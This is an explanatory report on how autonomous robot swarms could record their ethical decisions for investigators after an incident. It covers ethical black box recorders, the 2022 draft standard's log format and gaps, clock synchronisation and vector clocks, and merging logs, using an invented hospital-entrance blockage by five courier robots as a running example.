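# Recording and after-the-fact verification of ethical decisions by autonomous robot swarms

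## Robot swarms, ethical decisions and the need for a record

A robot swarm is a group of robots that works without central control. Each robot acts on what it senses nearby and on messages from its neighbours, and the group's behaviour arises from these local actions. The idea comes from social insects such as ants, which forage and build with no individual in charge. "Multi-robot team" is the wider term for any group of robots that work together, including groups directed by a central planner.

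When a swarm causes harm, investigators must establish what each robot sensed, decided and did, and whether that behaviour broke the ethical rules set for it. They need a record that the robots kept while working, and a way to check that record against the rules. Researchers have proposed or built parts of both, mostly for single robots, for software agents or in simulation.

Much of the difficulty comes from emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole group that is not written into any single robot's program. In most engineered systems an emergent property is a bug to be fixed, as Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*. Swarm engineers want emergence because it is how the group gets its work done, but unwanted group behaviour can arise in the same way. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future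 of drone warfare* describes a simple case, the Russian V2U attack drone. Each V2U in a group has wings of a different colour, and the colour fixes its place in the queue of targets. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over the first one's target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may jump the queue, and the drones behind it will follow. This queue-jumping is not programmed, but results from applying a sensible rule when a drone's view is obstructed.

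### Swarms, fleets and what is in use

Many groups of robots that look like swarms are centrally commanded fleets. In warehouses, for example, a central planner routes hundreds of mobile robots (Zhou and Hunt, 2026, *Facultative Swarming*). If two of those robots collide, an investigator would naturally start with the planner's data. A swarm has no central planner, so it has no such data.

Zhou and Hunt propose a hybrid in which robots follow a central planner while conditions allow and switch to local rules when planning takes too long, radio contact fails or someone may have hacked the planner. One congested corner of a warehouse could run on local rules while the rest stayed under central control. They have shown this only in simulation, and only with slow planning as the trigger. They also warn of a "window of vulnerability" during the changeover, when only some robots have switched and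 neither the planner's guarantees nor the coherence of a swarm can be relied on. After an accident with such a hybrid, investigators would first have to work out which robots were under central control at the time.

Winfield and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that they knew of no commercial deployment of strict swarms. In June, Kegeleirs and Birattari (2025), in *Towards applied swarm robotics*, also found none in commerce or industry. They attributed much of this to the robots available for research, which are cheap, small and unreliable; in most "foraging" experiments, the robots do not carry any real object. No later report of a civil deployment has turned up, but this does not prove that none exists.

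The multi-robot systems that have spread in civil use are supervised fleets. According to *The BVLOS revolution continues*, a sponsored article by the drone maker Skydio, the US aviation regulator allowed the Las Vegas police in September 2025 to have one pilot supervise up to four drones, and has since approved a dozen more public safety agencies. The pilot dispatches each drone and is responsible for it, so these fleets are multi-robot teams rather than swarms.

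Military use is further along and harder to classify. The drone software company Swarmer (2026) claims to have supported more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024, but this total does not show how many involved several drones acting together. According to The Straits Times, the company's first reported success with a group came in September 2025, with one scout and two bombers under a single operator, so a good part of the 100,000 missions may not have involved swarms. The company has also tested groups of up to 25 drones. Its revenue for July to September 2026 was only $25,600, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Swarmer completes acquisition of Ukrainian drone maker Vataga Drone's intellectual property*. That suggests very modest sales, though it is a poor guide to how much soldiers use the software.

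Other armies are still experimenting with swarms. The Norwegian Army has received its first swarm drones under a development contract, according to *The Army has received its first swarm drones* by FFI, the defence research institute whose work underlies the software. The operator chooses what the drones should do, and the software works out how. In September 2026 the British government's defence laboratory, Dstl, announced that the British Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with eight drones. A brigadier quoted in the announcement described true swarms as robots "commanded as collaborative groups". A centrally planned fleet would also fit that description, so the military term "swarm" does not specify who or what coordinates the drones.

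The closest match to the strict definition is a 72-hour trial near Delhi, described in Business Standard's *India tests edge-native drone swarms that adapt, decide and act* (June 2026). The drones exchanged plans directly, without a central control station, and when one returned with a low battery, the others split its search area among themselves. In the attack scenario, a human operator still had to give approval before the drones continued. This account comes from the two companies that ran the trial.

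### Ethical decisions without ethical reasoning

In this report, an ethical decision is a choice that affects people's safety, privacy, access or fair treatment, whether or not the robot reasons about ethics. For example, a courier robot with one line of code that makes it stop when a person comes within a metre makes an ethical decision each time it stops or drives on.

This breadth is deliberate and fits existing practice. BS8611, the British Standards guide to the ethical design of robots, defines ethical harm as anything likely to damage people's psychological well-being or the well-being of society and the environment, which goes well beyond injury. Winfield and colleagues apply the guide to a fictional swarm of courier robots that carry parcels and pastries around a neighbourhood. They rate the risk of collisions and obstructions as medium, along with the risk that the robots' cameras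 and microphones gather sensitive information about people's homes and workplaces. They rate the risk of unequal access as high, because only well-off communities may be able to afford the robots.

That last risk shows a limit on what robots can record. Councils and buyers decide which streets get robots at all, and investigators will not find that decision in any robot's memory. A robot can, however, record the decisions it makes itself, such as which of two waiting residents to serve first.

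Winfield and colleagues consider obstructions that include a crowd of robots at a hospital entrance. In an invented incident based on that possibility, five courier robots, R1 to R5, arrive separately at a hospital entrance. Each stops for people nearby, as it should, and moves off later. Times are in seconds from when R1 stops.

| Robot | Starts waiting | Moves off |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0 | 25 |
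| R2 | 4 | 27 |
| R3 | 7 | 30 |
| R4 | 9 | 32 |
| R5 | 12 | 34 |

Waiting robots block the entrance when there are four or more of them. R4 is the fourth to arrive, at 9 s, and R5 is the fifth, at 12 s. R1 leaves at 25 s, but the entrance stays blocked until R2 leaves at 27 s and the remaining three robots leave room to pass. The robots therefore block the entrance for 18 seconds and delay a patient, even though every sensor worked and every robot stopped correctly for the people around it.

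### Why a swarm is harder to hold to account

With a single robot, investigators can usually look for the moment when it did the wrong thing. The hospital incident has no such moment, because no robot chose to block the entrance and no planner sent five robots there at once. No single robot's presence made the difference either. If any one of the five had been absent, the other four would still have blocked the entrance for at least 13 seconds. A search for faulty robots, the natural first step after an accident with a machine, would find nothing.

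Investigators also cannot rely on running the robots again. Swarms are typically stochastic, as Winfield and colleagues note, so chance affects what the robots do and the same starting point can lead to different results. If R4 and R5 had reached the hospital 20 seconds later, there would never have been more than three robots at the door. Many re-runs might show how often such a blockage happens, but not what happened on the day.

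A witness can count five robots, but Winfield and colleagues expect swarms of tens, hundreds or thousands, and even millions for medical nanorobots. An operator in charge of that many robots cannot follow each one and has to rely on a display that combines their data.

That operator is also the easiest person to blame. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, examines drone swarms that work with human operators in disaster response. Longo borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest the system who absorbs the blame for failures with much wider causes. In the hospital case, this might be whoever was at the console that morning. Without a record, that person would struggle to show that no warning had appeared on the screen.

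### Before, during and after

People can check a swarm's behaviour at three different times, and the three kinds of check do different jobs.

Before deploying a swarm, engineers use mathematical proof, simulation and trials with real robots to try to verify that it will behave acceptably in every situation it may meet. Proof becomes harder as the swarm grows because the number of possible states multiplies, a problem called state explosion. If one robot can be in ten states, five robots can be in 100,000 combinations of states, and fifty robots can be in 10⁵⁰. Kegeleirs and Birattari describe newer statistical methods that work better for large groups but have other drawbacks, and they find that researchers often rely on demonstrations instead. Control software that works in a simulator may fail on real robots, and software that works on one type of robot may fail on another. Zhou and Hunt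 likewise say that emergent behaviour is hard to certify formally.

Monitoring takes place while the swarm is running and is the only one of the three that can stop harm already under way. A monitor that counted robots at the hospital door could have signalled R4 to wait farther away. It would have needed current information from many robots at once, over radio links that may be slow or broken. Someone would also have had to think of counting robots at doors beforehand.

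Checking after an incident can prevent nothing in the case at hand. In one respect, though, it is a much easier problem than verification, because the investigators have to examine one history and not every history that might have occurred. For the hospital, they need ten times and a rule about how many robots may wait. The price is that they depend entirely on what somebody recorded. If R4's arrival time is missing, no amount of reasoning about the robots' software will bring it back. (Winfield and colleagues find a place for all three kinds of check in their governance framework.)

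### "Is there a way to analyse swarm failures?"

Hunt and Hauert (2020), in *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, list this question third among ten that they thought designers should answer before releasing a swarm. The first two are whether the use is ethical and whether it complies with the rules of the place where the swarm will work. The fourth is whether users can step in to prevent unwanted behaviour. The other six come in pairs, one question about the individual robot and one about the swarm, on physical harm, unsafe behaviour and security against attackers. The pairing matters for the hospital case because each courier robot might pass the question about individual behaviour even though the group would fail the one about the swarm. Hunt and Hauert give a very similar example of warehouse robots that block the exit routes.

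Hunt and Hauert answer the third question with a "black box" modelled on aircraft flight recorders. It would keep short-term recordings of what the robots did in response to their sensor readings and communications. They took the idea from Winfield and Jirotka's ethical black box, a device or software module that securely records a robot's time-stamped sensor data, actions and decisions for investigators. The robots could make the recordings on board, or an external camera system could record the whole operation. Hunt and Hauert offer this as a suggestion in a short commentary. They built no recorder, and their main example, a swarm of 100 small floating robots that look for pollution in a harbour, is hypothetical.

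The choice between robot and camera matters because each can miss something the other records. A camera over the hospital door would record the blockage, including the five robots, the times and the patient, but not why R3 stopped. R3's own log could supply the reason, but R3 may never have detected how many other robots were there. Longo asks for audit mechanisms that preserve the reasons available at the time as well as the outcome, and for a swarm that probably means using both sources.

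"Short-term" recording is a problem too. A recorder with limited memory overwrites old data unless a signal stops it. In an aircraft or a car, a crash is an obvious signal, but at the hospital there was no crash and no fault. If the robots keep one hour of data and the patient complains the next day, they will already have overwritten the evidence.

Keeping all the data for longer conflicts with privacy. Hunt and Hauert themselves see an advantage in very simple robots storing little information, and Winfield and colleagues want courier robots to delete their video as soon as possible after processing it. The images that would confirm that people were near R3 when it stopped also show hospital patients and visitors.

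## What an ethical black box records in one robot

Hunt and Hauert borrowed their black box for swarms from work on single robots, and almost every recorder built so far serves one robot. A draft standard from 2022 specifies the format of the entries almost character by character, which is enough detail to work out what investigators might find in R5's log after the hospital incident and what they would not.

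### From aircraft to robots

In the late 1940s, "black box" was Royal Air Force slang for navigation instruments, and it later came to mean any apparatus in a sealed container. According to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), it did not come to mean the flight data recorder specifically until the mid-1960s. Larger aircraft had begun to carry these recorders in 1958. Early recorders stored little more than the positions of the aircraft's surfaces and the pilots' control movements, while modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters.

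Cars have a smaller version of the flight recorder, called an event data recorder. The engineering association IEEE published a standard for these recorders in 2004 and a revision in 2021. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), a flight recorder typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds.

In 2017, Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* that robots and autonomous systems should continuously record their sensor data and "relevant internal status data". They argue that investigators will need this record to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and so to establish who is responsible. The internal data matter more in a robot than in an aircraft, because an aircraft also carries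 a voice recorder, and the pilots' conversation may show why they acted as they did. Robots have no such conversation, so the recorder has to store the software's decisions.

Winfield and Jirotka also predicted that robots without a recorder would be unlikely to win public trust. This prediction rests on the example of aviation, where the recorder is only one part of a much larger system. In *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues accept that the recorder is only one part, and attribute the safety benefit to the whole investigation, with its witnesses and experts, rather than to the recorder.

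Winfield and colleagues call the black box ethical "because it would be unethical not to have one", as they explain in a footnote to their 2020 framework. The word does not describe what the box records, so a robot with no ethical rules in its software can also carry one. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) does call for a log of the ethical layer, the part of the software that evaluates possible actions against ethical rules, but does not specify which data to record, how often or for how long.

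### Inside the 2022 draft

The draft covers a software module that can run inside the robot's controller or as a separate program connected over a network. It does not cover the hardware, so it does not require the recorder to survive a fire or a fall.

The robot's controller sends the recorder sensor readings, motor commands, the motors' actual positions and the software's decisions. The recorder sends nothing back, so a fault in it should not change what the robot does. This one-way flow also protects the evidence, because if the robot acted on its own log, the log would become part of the events under investigation.

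The recorder holds one "meta data" record, one "data data" record and as many "robot data" records as it has room for. The meta data record identifies the robot. It must contain the robot's name, its manufacturer, the name and version of the recorder, and the contact details of a responsible person. The operator and the robot's serial number are optional. In the draft's example, the robot's name is "NAO", which is the name of a model, and there is no serial number. This is harmless with one robot in a laboratory, but if the courier company did the same, R1 to R5 would have identical meta data, and an investigator with five memory cards could not tell from the meta data which card was R5's.

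The data data record is an index that gives the number of robot data records in the store, the position for the next one, and the dates and times of the oldest and newest. An investigator can use it to check quickly whether the log still covers the incident.

The robot data records hold the operational history. Every field starts with a four-character label. "actD" holds the movement that the controller demanded from a motor, and "actV" holds the movement that followed, so a difference between them can reveal a mechanical fault. Other fields hold the battery level, Wi-Fi status, sound clips, camera stills, text commands and replies, and readings from touch, infrared and several other sensors. "decC" holds a four-digit code for the robot's decision, followed by the reason in words. Manufacturers can use "sysX" for anything else.

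The suggested default is one entry every two seconds for motors and short-range sensors, and one every ten seconds or less often for camera stills. Irregular events, such as a user's command, get an entry when they happen. Two seconds is rather coarse for the hospital. The blockage lasts from R4's stop at 9 s to R2's departure at 27 s, and if each event can appear in a log up to two seconds late, its calculated length could be 16 to 20 seconds. Treating every decision to stop or go as an irregular event would remove most of this error.

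### What R5 would have written

Suppose that R1 stopped at exactly 10:00:00 on 14 September 2026, so that R5 stopped at 10:00:12. R5's recorder might then hold this robot data record:

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| RD | Robot data record |
| recS 010:00000nnn | Ten fields; nnn stands for the number of characters |
| ebbD 2026:09:14 | Date on the recorder's clock |
| ebbT 10:00:12:000 | Time on the recorder's clock |
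| botT 10:00:12:00 | Time on the robot's own clock |
| actV 001:+0000.00 | Left wheel not turning |
| actV 002:+0000.00 | Right wheel not turning |
| irSe 01:870 | Front infrared sensor: something close |
| decC 0001:person within 1 m | Decision 1 (stop) and the reason |
| wifi 1:72 | Connected, signal strength 72 out of 99 |
| chkS 5E1B90C4 | Checksum (an invented value) |

The entry records why R5 stopped, but it doesn't show that R5 was at the hospital or that four other robots were already waiting there.

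In 2020, Winfield and colleagues expected a recorder for Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors, to log the robot's coordinates. The 2022 draft has no field for position or for messages from other robots, though the second omission is understandable in a standard for robots that deal with people. The courier company could put both into sysX, but every manufacturer would then choose its own format, and an investigator with robots from two companies would lose much of the benefit of a standard.

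How long the entry survives depends mostly on the camera. Once the recorder has filled its robot data records, it starts again at the first, so each new record overwrites the oldest. Each still in the draft's example log is 307,200 bytes, which the recorder writes as 614,400 characters of hexadecimal text, two per byte. At one still every ten seconds, that is about 221 megabytes an hour. R5's entry has about 160 characters, and one such entry every two seconds takes only 0.3 megabytes an hour. A one-gigabyte store would therefore last about four and a half hours with the camera and more than four months without it.

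With a store of that size and the camera on, R5's entry would be overwritten by the next day. The draft contains no command to stop this after an incident, so somebody would have to copy the data before then.

### Optional reasons and weak checksums

R5's entry contains far more than the draft requires. In a robot data record, only the size, the date, the two times and the checksum are compulsory. Every field about what the robot sensed, did or decided is optional, including decC. A manufacturer could therefore comply with the draft and produce a log that shows little except that the recorder was running.

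Some of this freedom is sensible, since a robot without a gyroscope has no gyroscope readings to log. But every robot the draft covers makes decisions, so the same reasoning does not justify leaving decisions out. A manufacturer that uses decC may still leave the reason blank, and the manufacturer or operator decides what each code means. Investigators who found "0001" with no reason and no list of codes would learn almost nothing from it.

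The code should arguably be compulsory and the reason optional. A robot that follows a few explicit rules can log which rule applied, but one controlled by a neural network may have no reason that fits into a phrase, and a compulsory field would encourage manufacturers to fill it with something plausible. Any logged reason is only what a programmer arranged for the software to write. The infrared reading in the same entry matters because investigators can check the reason against it.

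The checksum is a short number that the recorder calculates from the rest of the record. If a failing memory card changes a character, recalculating the checksum will almost certainly give a different number and reveal the damage. The draft specifies a "non-cryptographic" function, which engineers choose for speed rather than resistance to attack, so anyone able to change "person within 1 m" in the record can also calculate a matching checksum. Detecting deliberate forgery would require cryptographic protection that the draft lacks.

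The draft also specifies a 64-bit checksum but allots it eight hexadecimal characters, which hold only 32 bits at four bits each. Thirty-two bits would be plenty for detecting accidental damage, since a random change would go unnoticed about once in 4.3 billion cases. The main problem is that two manufacturers might shorten the checksum in different ways, and software written for one company's recorder would then report the other's intact records as damaged.

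The draft's example of a robot data record also omits the robot's own time, which is compulsory. In the example log, a user's "Run" command has the same time as the "Halt" command eight records earlier. The draft fixes the number of records but not their size, and it doesn't explain how a 614,400-character still image can replace a 160-character entry without overwriting the next one. First drafts are partly meant to bring out such problems, and Winfield and colleagues published this one as a request for comments.

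Explanations create a harder conflict. Winfield and colleagues say one benefit of a standard recorder is that a robot could answer a user who asks, "Why did you just do that?" They admit in a footnote that the robot's control system would have to read its own recorder to do so, which would break the one-way rule, but they offer no solution. One possibility is to give the explaining software a separate copy of the recent data, so that nothing flows back from the recorder.

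### Recorders for real robots

Winfield wrote his first recorder for the e-puck, a small two-wheeled research robot. The version described in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) logs two motors, eight infrared sensors, the battery level and a decision code, but not the e-puck's camera or accelerometer. He also suggests adding a reason, for example a code for turning left, an angle of 40 degrees and the words "avoid obstacle right". Engineers could reuse most of the program for any robot and write only the list of fields and the function that fetches the data. For e-pucks with Wi-Fi, he expected the recorder to request data from the robot, which would have to use some of its computing time to reply.

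By May 2022 there was also a recorder for MiRo, a robot that resembles a small animal. Winfield (2022) reports in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* that his team had tested both recorders, but gives no results.

RoboTIPS, the research project behind the draft, ran more informative tests by staging accidents. In July 2022, two investigators correctly worked out a Pepper care robot's part in an accident, using the robot's log, witnesses and the scene itself. In June 2023, another group found out why a toy robot dog had misbehaved. It is hard to say how much the recorder contributed, because the team that developed it also designed these exercises and does not describe a second group working without the log.

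An exercise in February 2024 better shows what investigators can and cannot learn from a log. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a recorder the team built to take 12 values once a second from a powered suit for the arms. Six values covered the muscle sensors and the resulting decisions to move the elbows, and the other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. The suit sent the values by Bluetooth to a laptop, which stored them in a text table.

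In the staged accident, the suit lost power while its wearer, playing a warehouse worker, was lifting boxes. All the values in the log fell to zero, so the investigators concluded with high confidence that the power had failed. They were much less sure about an earlier scuffle, in which a colleague accused the wearer of using the suit to push him. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which supported the wearer. But an unstaged fault had kept the muscle-sensor data out of the log, so the investigators could not rule out a push.

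The zeros were ambiguous because a broken recorder might also have produced them. The investigators' discussion afterwards led to a proposal for a "heartbeat", a regular entry that means only that the robot is on and working. The investigators had also struggled to read the data and wanted a tool to plot or replay it.

The recorder closest to the courier robots' work comes from a project on teams of wheeled robots that move beds and trolleys around hospitals. In *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments*, Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues (2022) built a prototype from a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with a database on its memory card. In their design, the recorder monitors data traffic inside the robot and has its own power supply, so it should keep running if the robot loses power. They plan to copy the data to a central server after each mission, while the robot is at its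 charging station.

A configuration file lists what to record, and it can include messages sent through Zyre, software that lets machines on a network exchange messages directly. That would fill one of the gaps in the draft standard. To save space, filters can drop readings that have hardly changed. But when a robot stands still, as R5 does for 22 seconds, a gap in its log could mean either that nothing changed or that the recorder failed, unless there is a heartbeat. Mitrevski and colleagues present this as early work on a single robot in a team and leave monitoring several robots for later.

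Other groups have built recorders for service robots. In *A Modular and Portable Black Box Recorder for Increased Transparency*, Schmidt, Kirchhoff and von Stryk (2022) derived requirements from earlier research, designed a recorder that engineers can move between robots, and tested an open-source version on data from real robots. They tested whether the recorder could handle realistic data, but did not use it to explain an accident. *Data recording for responsible robotics* (2023) presents a recorder for GARMI, a humanoid robot that assists in healthcare. The recorder's designers derived four technical requirements from interviews, fieldwork, and ethical and legal analysis.

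No figures were found for the price of any of these recorders, or for how much of the robot's computing time and battery power they use. A hospital with one expensive care robot could probably ignore both. They would matter more in a swarm, where the owner has to buy a recorder for every robot and the robots may be small and cheap.

### The standard since 2022

When Winfield announced draft 0.1, he called it incomplete because it covered only the data and their format. He promised further versions, but none has turned up. RoboTIPS later presented the open standard at a meeting with British policy makers, and the Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots* still directs readers to the 2022 document. RoboTIPS was funded until February 2024, according to UWE Bristol's *RoboTIPS Responsible Robots for the Digital Economy*. The project's news continues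 to March 2025 and doesn't mention a new draft.

The 2024 exoskeleton paper also cites the 2022 version, and the heartbeat appears there only as a recommendation. Unpublished work may exist, but the public standard seems not to have moved past its first draft. A company could build courier robots to that standard today and still not record any of the robots' decisions.

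## Recording a whole swarm

If each of the five courier robots had a recorder, investigators would still need to join the five logs into one history. That history, which also includes the operators' console logs, is the swarm record. Winfield and colleagues want operators to collect three kinds of data for it: each robot's activity, the disposition of the robots in the swarm as a whole, and any interventions by the operating team.

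A good recorder for a single robot already covers "activity", which means battery status, sensor inputs, motor outputs and behaviour. The swarm's disposition, meaning the positions of all its robots, is harder to record because no single robot has that information. A robot may have detected two of its neighbours and missed the others, for example. Somebody has to calculate the disposition afterwards from the positions in the separate logs, or film the swarm as it operates.

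The console's log should include the alerts and robot positions on the display as well as any interventions. Nobody intervened at the hospital, so a log of interventions alone would be empty and would not show whether the operator had any warning.

### Messages, versions and traces

Robots in a swarm influence one another by radio, so investigators need to know which messages each robot sent and received. *Efficient Two-Layered Monitor for Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems*, a 2020 technical report, divides events in a distributed system into send, receive and local events. R5's entry in the draft format for an ethical black box contained only local events. Adding send and receive events is not difficult. *UB-ANC Drone* (2015) describes a drone test bed that can log an identifier, source and destination for each data packet. An investigator could use such identifiers to match a message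 in R4's log to its arrival in R5's.

The software version matters because two robots with the same sensor readings may act differently if only one has the latest update. The draft standard has a field for the robot's "version or model no", but the field is optional. It is also part of the meta data record, and each recorder holds only one such record. If the company updated R3 the day after the incident, the record might show only the new version. Writing the software version to the log at every start-up would avoid this.

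Robots also affect each other through their surroundings. Ants do this with scent trails, and robots can do it by moving objects, leaving marks or standing in the way. At the hospital, the first four robots may have forced people to walk around them and closer to R5, which then stopped. R5's log would record a person within a metre, but none of the five logs would record why the person was there.

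Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner (2016) give a similar example in *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures*. Someone leaves a cleaning robot in a room with a vase and returns to find the vase broken. The robot's log contains a bump 15 seconds after the previous one. Bumps against walls usually come about 30 seconds apart when the robot crosses the room and 5 seconds apart when it turns, so it probably hit something else. It could have hit the vase, or a cat that then jumped into the vase in fright. Video might show which. Kacianka and colleagues also want engineers to be able to extend a log later, because nobody can list every relevant event in advance.

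There appears to be no ethical black box for a swarm beyond Hunt and Hauert's suggestion. Winfield and colleagues also knew of no work on investigating swarm accidents when they wrote their framework. Swarms large enough to need such a recorder have already flown. *Mission Oriented Miniature Fixed-wing UAV Swarms* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports field trials with 21 drones that each made their own decisions. Ordinary drone logs, such as those *UB-ANC Drone* describes, could supply the data for a swarm record, but somebody would still have to combine them.

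### Clocks and the order of events

Suppose that R4 broadcasts "entrance full" at 11.8 s by its own clock, and R5 starts waiting at 12.0 s by its own. If R5 already had the message, investigators will want to know why it joined the crowd anyway, a question that does not arise otherwise.

Suppose the two clocks can differ by up to 0.5 s. When R4's clock showed 11.8, R5's could have shown anything between 11.3 and 12.3, so R5 may have stopped up to 0.7 s after the broadcast or up to 0.3 s before it. Sorting the two entries by time would still put the broadcast first and make it look as if R5 ignored a warning.

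An error of this size can easily arise. A clock that gains 20 millionths of a second every second will be half a second fast after about seven hours. Robots can correct their clocks over a network, but the messages take time to arrive, so some error remains. Each robot and its recorder may have separate clocks, so five robots may have ten clocks between them. An investigator has to be careful not to compare R4's recorder clock with R5's robot clock.

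The computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed in 1978 how to order events without a common clock. One event "happened before" another if both took place on the same machine and the first came earlier, or if the first was the sending of a message and the second was its receipt. The same holds if a chain of such steps leads from the first event to the second. If no chain connects two events, neither happened before the other in Lamport's sense, and neither can have influenced the other through a message.

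*Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (Bonakdarpour, Momtaz and colleagues, 2024) uses clock readings to order events. If ε is the largest possible difference between any two clocks, an event at time *t* on one machine happened before an event at time *t′* on another whenever *t* + ε ≤ *t′*. With ε at 0.5 s, this rule orders all the arrivals and departures at the hospital, because they are all at least 2 s apart. R4's clock timed the start of the blockage and R2's timed the end, so the blockage lasted 18 s, give or take 0.5 s. But the rule can't order R4's broadcast and R5's stop, which are only 0.2 s apart.

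Only a logged receipt shows whether R5 had the message before the stop. If R5 logged the message's arrival at 11.9 s, the message came first, and if it logged 12.1 s, the stop did. Both entries use R5's clock, so any difference between R4's and R5's clocks does not affect the order of the two entries. Because a message cannot arrive before it is sent, a receipt at 11.9 s also means that R5's clock was at most 0.1 s ahead of R4's.

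If R5's log contains no receipt, the message may never have arrived, or R5 may not log receipts. Investigators can tell these apart only if they know what R5's recorder was set up to store.

When the order of some events is uncertain, one run can have several possible histories. *Understanding the Timed Distributed Trace of a Partially Synchronous System at Runtime* (2015) finds this for mobile robots whose clocks do not quite agree. One uncertain pair of events gives two histories, and twenty independent pairs give more than a million. Leaving these pairs unordered in the swarm record is still better than letting a sorting program choose an order for them.

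### Counting instead of timing

Robots can track the "happened before" relation with counters, which Lamport called logical clocks. Each robot adds one to its counter at every event and attaches the number to every message it sends. When a robot receives a message, it sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own number and the one in the message.

Suppose R4's counter is at 40 when it broadcasts a message and R5's is at 12. If the message arrives before R5 stops, R5 numbers the receipt 41 and the stop 42. If R5 stops first, it numbers the stop 13 and the receipt 41. An event that could have influenced another always has the lower number, but a lower number does not prove that an event came first. In the second case, the stop has number 13 and the broadcast has 40, yet the stop may have come slightly later.

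Vector clocks remove this ambiguity. Each robot keeps a list with one counter for every robot in the swarm and sends the whole list with each message. A robot that receives a message compares that list with its own, keeps the larger number in each position, then adds one to its own counter. If we ignore earlier messages, R4's broadcast might carry the list (0, 0, 0, 7, 0), and R5 might have logged four events so far.

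| What happened | R5's list when it stops | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Message arrived first | (0, 0, 0, 7, 6) | The broadcast happened before the stop |
| R5 stopped first | (0, 0, 0, 0, 5) | Neither happened before the other |

In the first row, each of R5's counters is at least as high as the matching counter in the broadcast. In the second row, R4's counter is higher in the broadcast and R5's is higher at the stop, so R5 cannot have received the message by then.

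A vector clock's list needs a counter for every robot, so it gets long in a large swarm. With 100 robots and four bytes per counter, each message would carry an extra 400 bytes, which may be more than the message itself. Vector clocks also cover only messages. If R5 stopped because R4 had pushed a pedestrian into its path, the counters would not connect the two events. Investigators would still need clock times and, ideally, camera footage.

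### How a robot football team merged its logs

Competitors in robot football have had to merge logs for years to find out why their team played badly. *Sophisticated Offline Analysis of Teams of Autonomous Mobile Robots*, by Thomas, Scholz and colleagues, describes a system that their group in Darmstadt has used since 2009 for humanoid footballers, and also for rescue robots. The teams are small rather than swarms, but the robots log locally and have no common clock.

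Every few seconds, each robot broadcasts its current time, and each teammate replies. The robot uses each reply to calculate the difference between its clock and the teammate's, assuming that the message and the reply take equally long. It logs this difference and sends it to the other teammates, without resetting either clock. The logged differences help if robot C replaces robot A during a match. A and C never ran at the same time, but each one's log contains the difference between its clock and that of teammate B, so the software can align the two logs.

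The method does not correct for clocks that drift apart, which hardly matters in a match of a few minutes. Couriers that work all day would have to log the differences between their clocks repeatedly, and an investigator would use the measurements nearest to the incident. Thomas and colleagues also filmed the matches and had to align each video with the logs by hand.

In one match, three robots seemed to go for the ball and got in each other's way. The developers suspected that the robots had failed to divide up their roles or that their radio messages had not got through. The merged logs showed that the role division and the radio had both worked. The software had sent the supporting robots to bad positions, where they crowded together and obstructed the goalkeeper as it tried to clear the ball. This resembles the hospital blockage, and it is evidence that merged logs can help explain a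 problem whose cause looks different from outside. However, the developers could read their own software, and outside investigators might take much longer to find the cause.

Even a small team of robots produces far more data than anyone can read. In ten minutes, about half a million messages passed between the robots' software components. Thomas and colleagues wrote programs to pick out significant moments, such as a goal or a sudden jump in a robot's estimated position. This left a few hundred events, about a thousandth of the full list. A similar program for courier robots could pick out every moment when several of them stood close together.

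*Message Flow Analysis with Complex Causal Links for Distributed ROS 2 Systems* (2022) describes how to trace individual messages in ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots. The method links each message that one program publishes to its receipt by others, then links the messages that go into a program to the ones that come out. With these links, investigators could see whether "entrance full" reached the part of R5's software that chose its next move or stopped at the radio.

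### How much data, and where to keep it

If each record takes 200 bytes and a robot writes ten a second, it produces 7.2 megabytes an hour, and 100 robots produce 720 megabytes an hour. This is 20 times the rate suggested by the draft standard, which is one entry every two seconds, but a robot moving at one metre per second would travel only 10 centimetres between records instead of two metres. One gigabyte of storage per robot would last almost six days.

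If each robot records camera stills at the draft standard's 221 megabytes an hour, 100 robots would produce almost 23 gigabytes an hour in total. Storing ordinary image files instead of hexadecimal text would roughly halve that. Raw video is impractical for most swarms, since Thomas and colleagues measured nearly a gigabyte a minute from a single robot.

Recording can also slow a robot down. On the football robots' old 500-megahertz processor, the control software ran at 16.4 cycles a second without logging and at 16.3 when logging everything except images. Saving one image a second cut the rate by a fifth, to 13.1. The draft standard's one-way data flow would not prevent this, because the recorder may use the same processor as the robot's control software. A newer processor solved the problem, but the USB stick that stored the data then became the bottleneck, and the football team settled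 for one image every five seconds.

The robots can keep their logs on board, send them to a ground station or copy them to neighbouring robots.

| Where the log is | If a robot is lost | If the network fails |
|---|---|---|
| On board | Its log goes with it | Every log stays complete |
| Ground station | Everything already sent survives | Nothing new arrives until the link returns |
| Neighbouring robots | Entries already copied survive | Copying continues only between robots still in contact |

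Storing records on board the robots needs no radio and works best when all the robots return. A ground station works better when some do not, but sending it every record from 100 robots would take 1.6 megabits a second, before overheads, on the radio channel that the robots need for their own messages. A ground station also adds a central point to a system designed to work without one.

The obvious compromise is for each robot to write every record on board and send copies when the network allows. A robot should delete an entry only after receiving confirmation that the copy is safely stored. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra et al., 2026) describes a monitoring system in which a coordinator for each group of robots writes an event to permanent storage before acknowledging it. If the coordinator fails before acknowledging the event, the robot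 keeps its copy.

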